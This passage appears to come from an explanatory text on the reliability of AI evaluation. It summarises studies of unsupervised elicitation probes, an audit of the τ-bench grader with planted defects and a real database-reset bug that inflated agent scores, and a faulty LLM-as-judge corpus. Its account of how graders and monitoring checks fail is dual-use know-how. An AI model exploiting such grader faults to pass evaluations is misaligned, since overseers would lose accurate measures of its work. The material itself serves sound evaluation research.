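Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested cases where that condition may not hold. They compared methods that use no labels with methods that learn from labels on easier tasks. In one experiment, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but most methods separated the statements by political leaning instead.

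Another experiment varied the proportion of safe and malicious computer commands in the training data, including sets that were 99 or 100 per cent safe. This resembles the example with harmless messages and matters because dangerous cases are usually rare. A third experiment mixed mathematical problems with political value judgements to test whether the methods would be less confident on questions with no objective answer.

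No method performed reliably on any of the three problems. Combining several probes, or combining unlabelled data with labels from an easier task, only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations were too optimistic because they used balanced datasets with clear answers, in which no other feature was more prominent than truth.

### Checking the program that marks the answers

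Researchers can also use relations and known answers to test the software that scores a model. Junjie Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers by using tools that read and change a database. The benchmark's grader runs a reference solution and compares the resulting database with the one the agent left. It also checks that the agent's reply contains certain information.

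Chen wrote five invariants that any grader should satisfy. For example, scoring an episode twice should give the same verdict, and the order of scoring should not matter. Three further checks used known answers. An agent that does nothing useful should fail, the reference solution should pass, and a reply with an accepted alternative spelling should count as correct.

Chen planted seven kinds of defect in the grader, each in several versions, to see which types of check would detect them. For each kind of defect and each type of check, the table shows whether any check of that type detected at least one version.

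| Defect in the grader | Invariants | Known-answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict depends on the order of scoring | detect | miss |
| It loses the record of the agent's actions | detect | miss |
| It passes every agent | miss | detect |
| It ignores the database | miss | detect |
| It rejects harmless differences in spelling | miss | detect |
| It changes the database and never restores it | detect | detect |
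| It fails to restore the database after an error | detect | detect |

A grader that passes every agent satisfies the invariants because its verdict never changes, but one episode in which the agent does nothing is enough to reveal the fault. If a grader's verdicts depend on the order of scoring, it may still grade the few episodes with known answers correctly, so detecting the fault requires comparing runs that score the episodes in different orders.

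Together, the checks detected 54 of the 57 planted faults that Chen could distinguish from the correct grader. They missed the same fault in three settings. The grader hid an internal error, so the check for errors treated the case as not applicable.

The audit also concerned a real defect in the grader, which ran the reference solution and left its changes in the database. The grader's first verdict was correct, and the benchmark's own software used only that one. But Chen's software scored each episode again after the session had ended, when the database already contained those changes, so it was comparing the reference solution with itself.

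Those scores recorded a correct database in 4,194 of 4,320 episodes. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the number fell to 2,883, and the overall success rate dropped from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent. The error differed among the four agents, and the one with the highest original score fell to third place.

Comparing the second score with a third would not have revealed the problem, because the grader would have compared the reference solution with itself both times. Comparing the first score with the second could reveal it, as could checking that the database still contained the agent's changes after the session. Testing the grader on a case with a known answer could also reveal it, since an agent that made no changes and only said goodbye received a pass for its database.

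Repeating an experiment can reproduce a false result if every repetition uses the same faulty material. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a study in which language models chose between a correct answer and a wrong one. One model chose correctly about 64 per cent of the time in Turkish and 96 per cent in English, and the gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500. Reading the answers revealed that a wrong setting had cut many of the Turkish wrong answers down to a few words, and the gap disappeared after Ballı corrected the setting. The statistical checks had missed the fault and made the false result look more convincing.

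Ballı then made 50 new items by changing a number in a correct sentence, and deliberately left 20 unchanged. Comparing each item with its original found all 20 of these. This simple relation can detect one kind of faulty item, but it would have accepted any shortened wrong answer that differed from the correct one.

Chen designed the planted defects, so the detection rate may not apply to faults that arise by accident. Chen also tried to use the checks on a second benchmark, but one of the known-answer checks needed the database that a correct solution should produce. Outside software could not reconstruct that database from the benchmark's records, so Chen could not estimate how well the method worked there.
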